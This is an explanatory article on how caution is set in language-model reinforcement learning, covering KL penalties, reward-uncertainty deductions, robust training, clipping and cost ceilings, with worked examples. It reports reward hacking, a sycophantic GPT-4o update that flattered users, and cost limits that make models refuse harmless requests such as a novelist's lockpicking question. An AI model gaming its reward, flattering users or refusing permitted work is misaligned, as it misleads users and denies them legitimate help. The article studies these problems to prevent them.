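# Who decides how pessimistic an AI system's training should be

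## What it means for AI training to be pessimistic

In machine learning, pessimism means valuing an option below its best estimate when there is little evidence about it. Developers use it when training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn part of their behavior from a score that never exactly measures what the developers want, and long training against it can produce a model that scores well but behaves badly. To guard against this, developers can keep the new model close to an older one, discount the score where it looks unreliable, or prepare the model for conditions worse than those in the data. Each method has a number that sets how cautious the training is.

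### How a score changes a language model

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability and writes by sampling from those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to write from a large body of text, and usually from sample answers as well. Reinforcement learning then changes which answers it tends to give.

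OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which trainers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Suppose the prompt asks how to treat a small burn. The model writes four answers, and a scoring program gives them scores, called rewards, of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. An optimizer then slightly changes the model's internal numbers, making the 0.9 answer and others like it more likely and the 0.2 answer less likely. The loop repeats with the next prompt, and a run often goes through thousands or millions of batches of prompts, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

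Researchers call the model in training the policy, an older word for a rule that maps each situation to an action. A robot's policy chooses an action, the world changes, and the policy must choose again. Lambert points out that the usual language-model case is simpler, because the prompt is the situation, the whole answer is one action, and the episode ends there. So we can think of the policy as choosing from a very long list of answers.

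### Why the reward is only a stand-in

Training produces millions of answers, faster than people can grade them, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would score an answer. It learns from comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If one answer scores a point higher, it predicts that about 73 percent of people will prefer that answer. Lambert reports that the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, learned from about 33,000 prompts. That is very little data compared with the range of answers a language model can write.

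Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that the gap between the score and real preference changes during training. The policy drifts toward kinds of answers that the comparisons never covered, where the reward model has to extrapolate and scores some answers too high. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so it favors these overrated answers. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure may stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the effect under controlled conditions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

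Rewards that come straight from users have the same weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. A click measures whether someone liked an answer, which is close to whether the answer was good, but it also rewards answers that people like and that aren't good.

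### A choice among three options

A small example shows how pessimism addresses this. A developer must choose one of three ways to answer a certain kind of question, using only old records that each show whether an answer solved the user's problem.

| Option | Times tried | Successes | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| B | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
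| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

C has the highest average, but three successes in four tries is weak evidence. If C really worked only 40 percent of the time, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of three or more successes. The problem grows with the number of options. If twenty options each work 40 percent of the time and each is tried four times, the chance that at least one succeeds three or more times is about 98 percent. The option with the highest average is then almost certain to have been lucky. A language model has far more than twenty possible answers to choose from.

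The penalty column follows a formula in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021):

penalty = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2N )

K is the number of options, N is how many times someone tried the option, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 10 percent. All three true success rates lie within one penalty of their averages with a probability of at least 90 percent. Subtracting an option's penalty from its average therefore gives a lower bound, which the true rate probably exceeds. A pessimist picks A, the option with the highest lower bound.

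Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a few lines of algebra to show why someone might choose A, even though it has the lowest average of the three. If the true rates lie within their bounds, A's true rate is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. So A can fall short of the best option by no more than the gap between that option's true rate and its own lower bound. If B is truly best, this gap is at most 0.29. The possible loss depends on how well the records cover the best option, and adding many options like C, whose averages are high by luck, barely increases it. Picking the highest average offers no such protection, because a single badly estimated option can have the highest average.

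However, the guarantee could be almost useless if C is the best option, since C's true rate could be close to 1 while its lower bound is 0.03. Pessimistic training therefore means passing up good options that nobody has tested.

Researchers worked out this rule for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from fixed data and cannot experiment. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients. When a learner can experiment freely, optimism makes sense. It adds a bonus to little-tried options, tries them, and soon finds out which are bad. With fixed data, it cannot try them, so it never finds out which ones it overrated. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, changed the bonus to a penalty and proved that, for one standard class of problems, no method can do much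 better in the worst case. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, stated the general principle of choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world.

During reinforcement learning on a language model, the policy constantly writes new answers, but there are no new human judgments of them unless the developer pauses to collect some. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so a high score for an unfamiliar answer is about as reliable as C's three out of four.

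### Three ways to build caution into training

By far the most common method is a penalty for moving away from an earlier model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of that model, the reference model, which is usually the one that reinforcement learning started from. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the sum, over all answers, of P times the natural logarithm of P/Q, where P is the policy's probability of giving an answer and Q is the reference model's. The result is in nats.

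Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each of them 50 percent. After training, the policy gives the first answer 90 percent and the second 10 percent. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

If the policy had not moved, the divergence would be zero. Suppose instead that the reference model assigns the second answer a probability of only 1 percent and training raises it to 50 percent. The probability shifts only a little more than before, but the divergence is 1.61 nats, more than four times as much, because the policy now often gives an answer that the reference model almost never gave. The order of the two models also matters, since swapping them in the first example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Lambert notes that KL divergence is not a true distance for this kind of reason, though people often call it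 one.

The KL coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model gives both answers 50 percent. If the reward model scores the first answer 1 and the second 0, training without a penalty would push the first answer to 100 percent. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With the same data and reward model, the first answer ends at 62 percent when β = 2, 73 percent when β = 1, and above 99.9 percent when β = 0.1.

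This pessimism is indirect. People usually compared answers that some earlier model had written, so distance from the reference model is a rough sign that evidence is scarce. But the penalty applies to every departure, including those where the reward model is right, and Wang and colleagues object that such safeguards suppress valuable improvements along with the errors.

A more direct method lowers the reward itself wherever the reward is in doubt. The developer might train several reward models and see how far they disagree. In the simplest case the policy then trains on

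μ − σ²/(2τ)

where μ is the average of their scores, σ² is the variance, a measure of their disagreement, and τ is the reward-uncertainty setting. A smaller τ means a larger deduction. If three reward models score one answer 7, 7 and 7 and another answer 4, 7 and 10, both answers average 7. The variance of the second set is 9, so at τ = 3 the disputed answer drops to 5.5 and the undisputed one stays at 7. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this rule from a more general one. They use a single symbol for τ and β to keep things simple, but they add that the two do different jobs and need not be equal. The deduction is only as good as the estimate of doubt behind it. Reward models that learned from the same comparisons can share a mistake, and then they agree and nothing comes off.

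Worst-case training starts from a different worry, that the world will differ from the training data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider every mix of prompts D that lies within a distance ρ of the training mix D₀, and train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them:

maximize, over policies, the minimum over all D with d(D, D₀) ≤ ρ of the average score on D

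The number ρ is the uncertainty radius. Say 80 percent of the training prompts are about programming, where the policy averages 0.9, and 20 percent are about medicine, where it averages 0.4. The overall average is 0.80. Under the distance measure that Mandal and colleagues mainly use, ρ = 0.1 allows a tenth of the prompts to change type. The worst mix is then 70 percent programming and 30 percent medicine, which lowers the average to 0.75. At ρ = 0.3, the average falls to 0.65. A larger radius makes training put more weight on improving the medical answers, even if the programming answers get somewhat worse.

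This method comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed planning for the worst case within a set of possibilities. Planners found that this could be far too conservative, and later researchers defined the set as a neighborhood around the observed data, with a radius the planner can adjust. Worst-case training can be too conservative in AI as well. Wang and colleagues applied a radius to the rewards instead of the prompts, and in their benchmark standard worst-case training reached a peak quality score of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary method. Their own variant reached 1.43. It guards against falling far behind the best policy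 available in each possible world, which is less demanding than doing well in the worst one.

A single training run can combine several of these settings, and how cautious the run is depends on all of them together. For example, the score that Mandal and colleagues maximize already contains a KL penalty, so their method needs both ρ and β.

### What the data leave open

The records support any of the three options, depending on the weight given to the penalty. With no penalty the choice is C, and with the full penalty it is A. With half the penalty it is B, at 0.58 against 0.56 for A and 0.39 for C.

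*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that no single penalty weight is best everywhere. A very heavy penalty works well when the records come from someone who nearly always chose the best option, since it amounts to copying the most common choice, but it does badly when the source is less reliable. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all have nearly the same worst-case guarantee when the data are fixed, and that any rule that is optimal in one situation does arbitrarily worse than the best possible in some other. Pessimism does well whenever the well-tested options include a good one, while optimism needs the bad options to be well tested, which is harder to satisfy. If chance decides which options get tested, the paper's bound on the loss favors pessimism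 over optimism at least 90 percent of the time with ten options. This is a decent argument for some caution, but it doesn't settle how much.

The right weight also depends on the goal. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) includes a proof that if the aim is the best average result given one's beliefs, the right penalty is zero. Someone who initially thought every success rate equally likely would, after seeing the records, estimate C's rate at 0.67 and B's at 0.65, and choose C. That choice is sensible for a person who faces many small decisions of this kind and can absorb the bad ones, but it is much harder to defend for a company about to release one model to hundreds of millions of people.

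So choosing β, τ or ρ depends partly on a judgment about which mistakes are worse, and people can't make that judgment from measurements alone. Someone has to choose the number each method needs, which raises the questions of who that should be and how others could tell whether they chose well.

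## Listing the settings that control caution

A reviewer who wants to know how cautious a training run was needs the value of every setting that affected caution, because a change in one can offset a change in another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports these values for a chatbot trained in three rounds. β alone would not show how caution changed, because it stayed at 0.1 throughout. After each round, the researchers made the newly trained model the next reference model, so the same β held the policy close to a model that had already changed. After the first round, they also lowered the limit on the average harmfulness of answers from 0 to −3, which made training stricter. They cut the weight on imitating the original sample answers from 8 to 2 and then to 1, which loosened another tie to the model's earlier behavior.

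The inventory for a run should cover at least these settings:

| Setting | What it restrains | More cautious | What the caution costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | Distance from the reference model | Larger | Good changes shrink along with bad ones |
| Reward-uncertainty setting τ | Reward for answers on which reward models disagree | Smaller | Good but unfamiliar answers lose out |
| Uncertainty radius ρ | Reliance on the training mix | Larger, up to a point | Lower average quality |
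| Clip width ε or drift threshold δ | Size of each update | Smaller | Slower learning, discarded answers |
| Stopping rule | Total training against the reward | Earlier | Improvements the run never reaches |
| Cost ceiling | Average harmfulness score | Lower | More refusals of harmless requests |

### The KL coefficient and the training method

β needs a note beside it naming the reference model, and another naming the training method. Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that β protects much less there. Preference data often contain a single judgment of each pair of answers, so the winner won every time. Fitting a 100 percent win rate exactly takes an infinite gap between the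 two scores, and no finite β can hold out against that. Training pushes the losing answer's probability toward zero, and it may move nearly all the probability to answers that nobody ever compared. A larger β slows this down without changing where it ends. In DPO, then, much of the caution comes from when the developer stops.

### Turning disagreement into a lower reward

The deduction for disputed answers, variance/(2τ), is a special case of a formula that Hahami and colleagues derive. Suppose several reward models score the same answer, and treat their scores as a probability distribution p over what the answer is really worth. Now imagine an opponent who wants the answer to look bad. The opponent may replace p with any other distribution Q but pays τ for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

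pessimistic reward = minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + τ × KL(Q ‖ p) ]

Let C be the average of e^(−r/τ) under p, and let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in p by e^(−r/τ)/C. Writing out the divergence between Q and Q* and rearranging gives

average of r under Q + τ × KL(Q ‖ p) = τ × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ × ln C

The last term is the same for every Q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the opponent does best by choosing Q*. That leaves

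pessimistic reward = −τ × ln( average of e^(−r/τ) )

When τ is very large, the penalty for moving away from p is so large that the opponent stays close to p. The formula expands into the mean, minus variance/(2τ), plus terms divided by τ², τ³ and so on. Everything after the mean vanishes as τ grows, which leaves the plain average.

For small τ, it helps to pull out the lowest score:

pessimistic reward = lowest − τ × ln( average of e^(−(r − lowest)/τ) )

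As τ shrinks, the exponential goes to zero for every score above the lowest, so the average inside the logarithm approaches the share of reward models that gave the lowest score. The logarithm of that share is a fixed number, so its product with τ goes to zero, which leaves the lowest score as the pessimistic reward. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, all the terms after the variance are exactly zero, and the pessimistic reward is the mean minus variance/(2τ) for any τ.

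Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer +1 and two score it −1, for an average of 0.6.

| τ | Weight the opponent puts on the two low scores | Pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |

A plain answer that all ten models score 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3 at every τ, because the opponent has no disagreement to exploit. It loses to the disputed answer at τ = 10 and beats it at τ = 1, and the order switches at about τ = 1.35. The scores don't change, so the choice of τ alone determines which answer training favors.

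At τ = 0.1 the variance shortcut gives −2.6, although no reward model scored the answer below −1. (The variance here is 0.64, from dividing by ten. Dividing by nine, as in the earlier example with three reward models, gives −2.96.) The shortcut assumes a bell curve, which has no lowest value, while these scores form two clusters. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default, because at small τ a single stray low score can dominate the exact formula, and a handful of reward models is little evidence about the finer shape of the uncertainty. The variance estimate is also imprecise, with a relative error of about 71 percent when there are five models. A reviewer should therefore note which formula the developer used and how many reward models fed it. Some developers choose a weight on the variance instead of τ. That weight equals 1/(2τ), so a larger weight is more cautious.

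When τ is tied to β, as in Hahami and colleagues' work, lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference model but also lowers τ, which makes the reward more pessimistic. Suppose the reference model gives the disputed answer and the plain one 50 percent each. With τ fixed at 10, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the disputed answer's share from 57 to 74 percent. With τ tied to β, the same change cuts it from 47 to 3 percent. A lower β usually means less caution, but here it means more, because the policy follows the reward more closely and the reward scores the disputed answer below the plain one. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the two penalties separate weights, which makes a training run much easier to interpret. They also prove that the trained policy falls short of any rival by at most twice the uncertainty weight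 times the average uncertainty about the rival's answers, so the guarantee is weak when the best answers are unfamiliar.

No value of τ can catch mistakes that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If an answer's true quality were one point lower and every model overrated it by one point more, the scores would be the same, so nothing in them, including the disagreement, can reveal the shared error. Only an outside check can, such as a program that verifies a calculation. Afrin and Shihab also show that averaging J models whose errors have an average correlation of c works no better than averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)c) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reward models do no better than about 1.8 independent ones.

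The drawback of a small τ is clearest when the untried option is better. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) had a program choose repeatedly between an option that pays off half the time and another that never appears in its records. With a heavy enough penalty on uncertainty, the program always took the familiar option, even when the other was better. Without a penalty, it briefly tried the unfamiliar option and then settled on the better of the two. It lost a little reward when the unfamiliar option was worse and gained much more when it was better. But the program had 100 turns to learn from its own choices, an opportunity that a chatbot doesn't have when it answers a stranger only once.

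### Penalties and limits

β and τ are prices, since each charges for every nat of divergence. A developer can set a limit instead, and look for the policy with the highest average reward among all those within K nats of the reference model.

Penalizing KL and limiting it can lead to the same policy. Suppose a policy maximizes average reward − β × KL and ends up K nats from the reference model. Any other policy within K nats has a penalty that is no larger. If it also had a higher average reward, its penalized score would be higher, which contradicts the assumption. So the best policy under a penalty weight of β is also the best under a limit of K nats.

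When the setting is a limit, training has to find the penalty weight that is just large enough to enforce it, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. If the limit never restricts the policy, the weight drops to zero. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) uses this step to turn a limit on KL divergence into a penalty, and *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) has a single formula that can include both a limit and a penalty.

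A fixed penalty and a fixed limit have different effects when something else changes, such as the scale of the rewards. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1 raised the probability of the better answer to 73 percent, which puts the policy 0.11 nats from the reference model. If the developer doubles the rewards and leaves β alone, the probability rises to 88 percent and the distance to 0.33 nats. A limit of 0.11 nats would have kept the probability at 73 percent, but the penalty weight needed to enforce it would have risen to 2. A reviewer should therefore ask how far the policy moved if the developer set a penalty, and what penalty weight was needed if the developer set a limit.

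The same holds for doubt about the reward, where Kuhn and colleagues connect a limit on KL divergence to the exponential formula above. In the ten-model example, setting τ = 1 moves the opponent's distribution 0.47 nats from the original distribution of scores, and an opponent with a hard limit of 0.47 nats would choose the same distribution. The average score under that distribution is −0.30. The limit version uses this average as the answer's reward, while the penalty version adds the opponent's KL penalty back and gives a reward of 0.18.

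### Training for a different mix of prompts

The radius ρ is a limit, and Mandal and colleagues apply it twice. They first train the reward model:

minimize, over reward models, the maximum over all D with d(D, D₀) ≤ ρ of the average prediction error on D

Here D₀ is the original mix of human comparisons. The policy is then trained against the resulting reward model, r̂, using the worst-case formula given earlier, with the KL penalty included in the score.

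In practice, searching every possible mix means changing the weights within each small batch of examples. In a batch of ten prompts, each starts with 10 percent of the weight. In the worst case at ρ = 0.2, all the weight on the two prompts where the policy does best moves to the one where it does worst, which then has 30 percent. At ρ = 1 there is no limit on the shift, and the whole update depends on the worst prompt in the batch.

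Mandal and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. Models trained the ordinary way averaged 72.3 percent. The average was 72.9 at a radius of ρ = 0.2, a gain no bigger than the noise between runs, and then fell to 61.0 at ρ = 0.4 and 46.4 at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.2, the reasoning score rose from 66.8 to 71.4, but the score on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5. A large radius is more cautious in theory, but at ρ = 1 the reward model picked the better answer less often than a coin flip would, making it too inaccurate to protect anyone.

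The radius also covers only changes in the mix of examples. r̂ stays fixed while the policy trains, so if it scores flattery too highly on every prompt, reweighting the prompts won't correct the error. Fisch and colleagues address this by training the policy to do well under the worst of a family of plausible reward models, which they show amounts to adding a further KL penalty. A run can therefore contain more than one KL penalty, and the inventory should list each.

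### Limits on each update, and when to stop

Developers also limit how far a policy can move in one update. The usual method, which *BandPO* (2026) describes as dominant for language models, is clipping. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token training maximizes

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. The advantage, A, measures how much better the result was than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Dai and colleagues used ε = 0.1, so if a token in a good answer started at 20 percent, raising its probability above 22 percent adds nothing more to the training objective in that update.

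A smaller ε means smaller steps and slower learning, but clipping can't replace a fixed reference model, because each update starts where the last one ended. A token whose probability rises by a tenth of its current value in each of ten updates goes from 20 to 52 percent. Xiong and colleagues point out that if every round measures distance only from the previous round, the reward ends up dominating the final policy.

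Clipping doesn't firmly limit a single update either, because it only removes the incentive to move further. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) explains that the upper limit applies only to tokens with a positive advantage, and the lower limit only to those with a negative one. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a token far above the upper limit with a negative advantage therefore still affects the update at full strength. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that clipping would cap the KL divergence of an update if every ratio stayed in range, but at ε = 0.1 its general bound is about 0.105 nats per token, or 105 nats for an answer of a thousand tokens. The bound is much tighter for small steps, but *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that clipping doesn't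 bound the divergence at all.

Ratios also measure relative change. Raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent breaks the limit although almost no probability has moved, while raising it from 80 to 88 percent is fine. Some developers therefore loosen the upper limit, so a run may have two values of ε to record. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) adds a different check, which drops a whole answer from the update if the average drift of its tokens exceeds a threshold δ. A smaller δ is more cautious but wastes more of the generated answers.

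The stopping rule limits the total amount of training. As training goes on, the policy drifts toward unfamiliar answers, and the training reward can keep rising after quality has started to fall, so the reward can't be used to decide when to stop. The rule may instead be a number of passes through the prompts (Dai and colleagues made three in the first two rounds and four in the last), a maximum distance from the reference model, or a drop on a separate test of quality. Stopping earlier is more cautious but gives up any real improvement still to come.

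If the developer has the model write several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the list should also include the number of answers. Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much the chosen answer is overrated grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from ten answers to a thousand raises the bound by a factor of about 1.7.

### Cost limits

A reward that combines helpfulness and harmlessness lets a very helpful answer make up for a harmful one. Dai and colleagues separated the two. Their reward model scores helpfulness, and a second model, the cost model, scores harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. Training then maximizes

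average reward, subject to average cost ≤ ceiling

A Lagrange multiplier enforces the ceiling, as it would a limit on distance. While the average cost is above the ceiling, the multiplier grows and harm counts for more in the next update. A lower ceiling is more cautious, and a ceiling of −3 leaves a safety margin below the boundary. Recording the setting as a "ceiling" avoids confusion over the symbol d, which Dai and colleagues define so that a larger value is stricter, while others use it for the ceiling itself.

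Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. The ceiling can't explain all of the improvement, because the team also collected new comparisons each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had tricked the model into harmful answers. The team isolated the method better in a narrower comparison, which replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers.

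The ceiling applies to the average, so individual bad answers can exceed it. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +9, the average is 0 and the policy meets a ceiling of 0. Dai and colleagues first defined the ceiling for every possible answer, then switched to the average because they could not enforce the stricter version with reinforcement learning.

The multiplier has its own settings, including its starting value and how fast it adjusts. Dai and colleagues made it adjust four times as fast after the first round. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also caps it. If the cap is too low, training may go over the ceiling whenever the extra reward exceeds the maximum penalty.

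*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed weight that applies only when the average cost is above the ceiling. The paper proves that a large enough weight keeps the overshoot small. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the developer will accept an overshoot of 0.1, a weight of 10 is enough. The experiments, however, used a moderate weight that was not calculated from the largest possible reward, so the proof may not cover them.

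A low ceiling also suppresses answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer is that it takes a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Lowering the ceiling would teach the policy to avoid such answers, whether or not they are good.

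*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee how likely the finished model is to meet the ceiling. Its own method attaches a probability to the ceiling, so the developer must also choose an acceptable chance of exceeding it. Some settings act only after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes each answer, so a reviewer who reads only the training log would not find those settings.

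## Checking what a published number means

A penalty coefficient listed in an inventory as β = 0.1 can produce strong caution, weak caution or none, depending on the code around it. To tell which, a reader has to know how the program estimated the KL divergence, where in the calculation it used the estimate, whether the reference model stayed fixed, how large the rewards were, and how the program combined the tokens of an answer.

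### Estimating the penalty

A program can't compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because that would mean summing over every answer they could write. It has the policy write some answers and estimates the divergence from those, token by token. Let u be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The two common estimators are

K1 = −ln u

K3 = u − 1 − ln u

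K1 and K3 are both right on average. In the earlier example, the reference model gives each of two answers 50 percent and the policy gives them 90 and 10 percent. K1 is 0.59 for the first answer and −1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.37 nats. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

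The developer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number, and training makes answers with a low total reward less likely. In the loss, the program calculates how the estimate would change if the policy changed slightly. Each placement accounts for only one of the two ways a policy change affects the true divergence, which depends on both each answer's estimate and the probability of getting that answer.

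For K1 in the loss, the average effect is exactly zero. K1 is the logarithm of the policy's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's part has a slope. The slope of ln π is the slope of π divided by π, so averaging over the policy's own answers gives

sum of π × (slope of π)/π = sum of the slopes of π = slope of 1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. In the example, raising the first answer's probability changes its logarithm at a rate of 1/0.9 and the second answer's at a rate of −1/0.1. The average is 0.9 × 1.11 − 0.1 × 10 = 0. The reference model has dropped out of the calculation, and a larger β only adds noise.

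Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimators in both places. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics questions with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The table lists their results beside the average pull in the two-answer example. A positive value means the policy is pulled back toward the reference model, and the correct value is 2.20.

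| Set-up | Average pull in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for the values in between. The stable runs scored about as well as runs with no penalty, which is consistent with the penalty's pull averaging zero.

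Subtracting K3 from the reward can push the policy in the wrong direction, away from the reference model. K3 is large for the second answer, which the policy now gives much less often than the reference model does. The subtraction lowers that answer's reward, so training makes the answer even rarer.

K3 in the loss restrains the policy, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that it lowers the divergence with the two models swapped. This hardly matters near the reference model. If the policy gives the first answer 55 percent, K3 and the correct penalty both pull with a strength of 0.20. Further away, K3 can be too strong, as in the table, or too weak. When training has raised an answer from 1 to 50 percent, the correct pull is 4.60 and K3 supplies 1.96. A weak penalty is a problem here because people probably judged few answers like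 this one.

Tang and Munos found the same pattern in experiments. When an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference, the correct version and the version with K3 in the loss traded reward against divergence about equally well. When they trained a small model to imitate a much larger and initially very different one, the correct version steadily reduced the divergence, while the version with K3 in the loss made little progress.

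In Shah and colleagues' tests at β = 0.05, Qwen did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by about 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions it had not trained for. Llama's gains were 16 and 4 percent. But a program checked the answers during training, so these results are weak evidence of which version best protects against a flawed reward model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, corrected K3 for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older copy that wrote the answer. This ratio adjusts for the copy's age and supplies the effect that K3 leaves out when it is used in the loss. Even when the policy and the copy match, so that the ratio is 1, its slope is not zero. In the example, the slope contributes −2.25, which reduces the pull from 4.44 to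 the correct value of about 2.2.

DeepSeek made the change because plain K3 produces very large updates for tokens whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the policy gives it 0.1 percent, plain K3 weights the update by 499, compared with 6.2 for the corrected version.

Even the corrected penalty treats each token separately. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that an early token also affects how unfamiliar the rest of the answer becomes, so they penalize earlier tokens for the divergence of later ones. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 96 percent of the problems in one mathematics test at least once in 16 tries, compared with 90 percent when trained with an ordinary penalty in the loss. Results for smaller models were mixed.

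### A reference model that moves

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating sample answers. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from the starting model only for the first 400. For the other 10,000, it measured how far the policy had moved since the last replacement. DeepSeek kept updating the reference model because a policy can move a long way over thousands of steps, and it wanted to leave the policy room to explore while keeping training stable.

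Each stretch of training that reaches its best policy multiplies the answers' probabilities by another factor of e^(reward/β). After i such stretches, the total factor is e^(i × reward/β), which is what a fixed reference model would give with a coefficient of β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 26 stretches, so if each had reached its best policy, its β of 0.001 could have allowed as much movement as a β of about 0.00004 with a fixed reference model.

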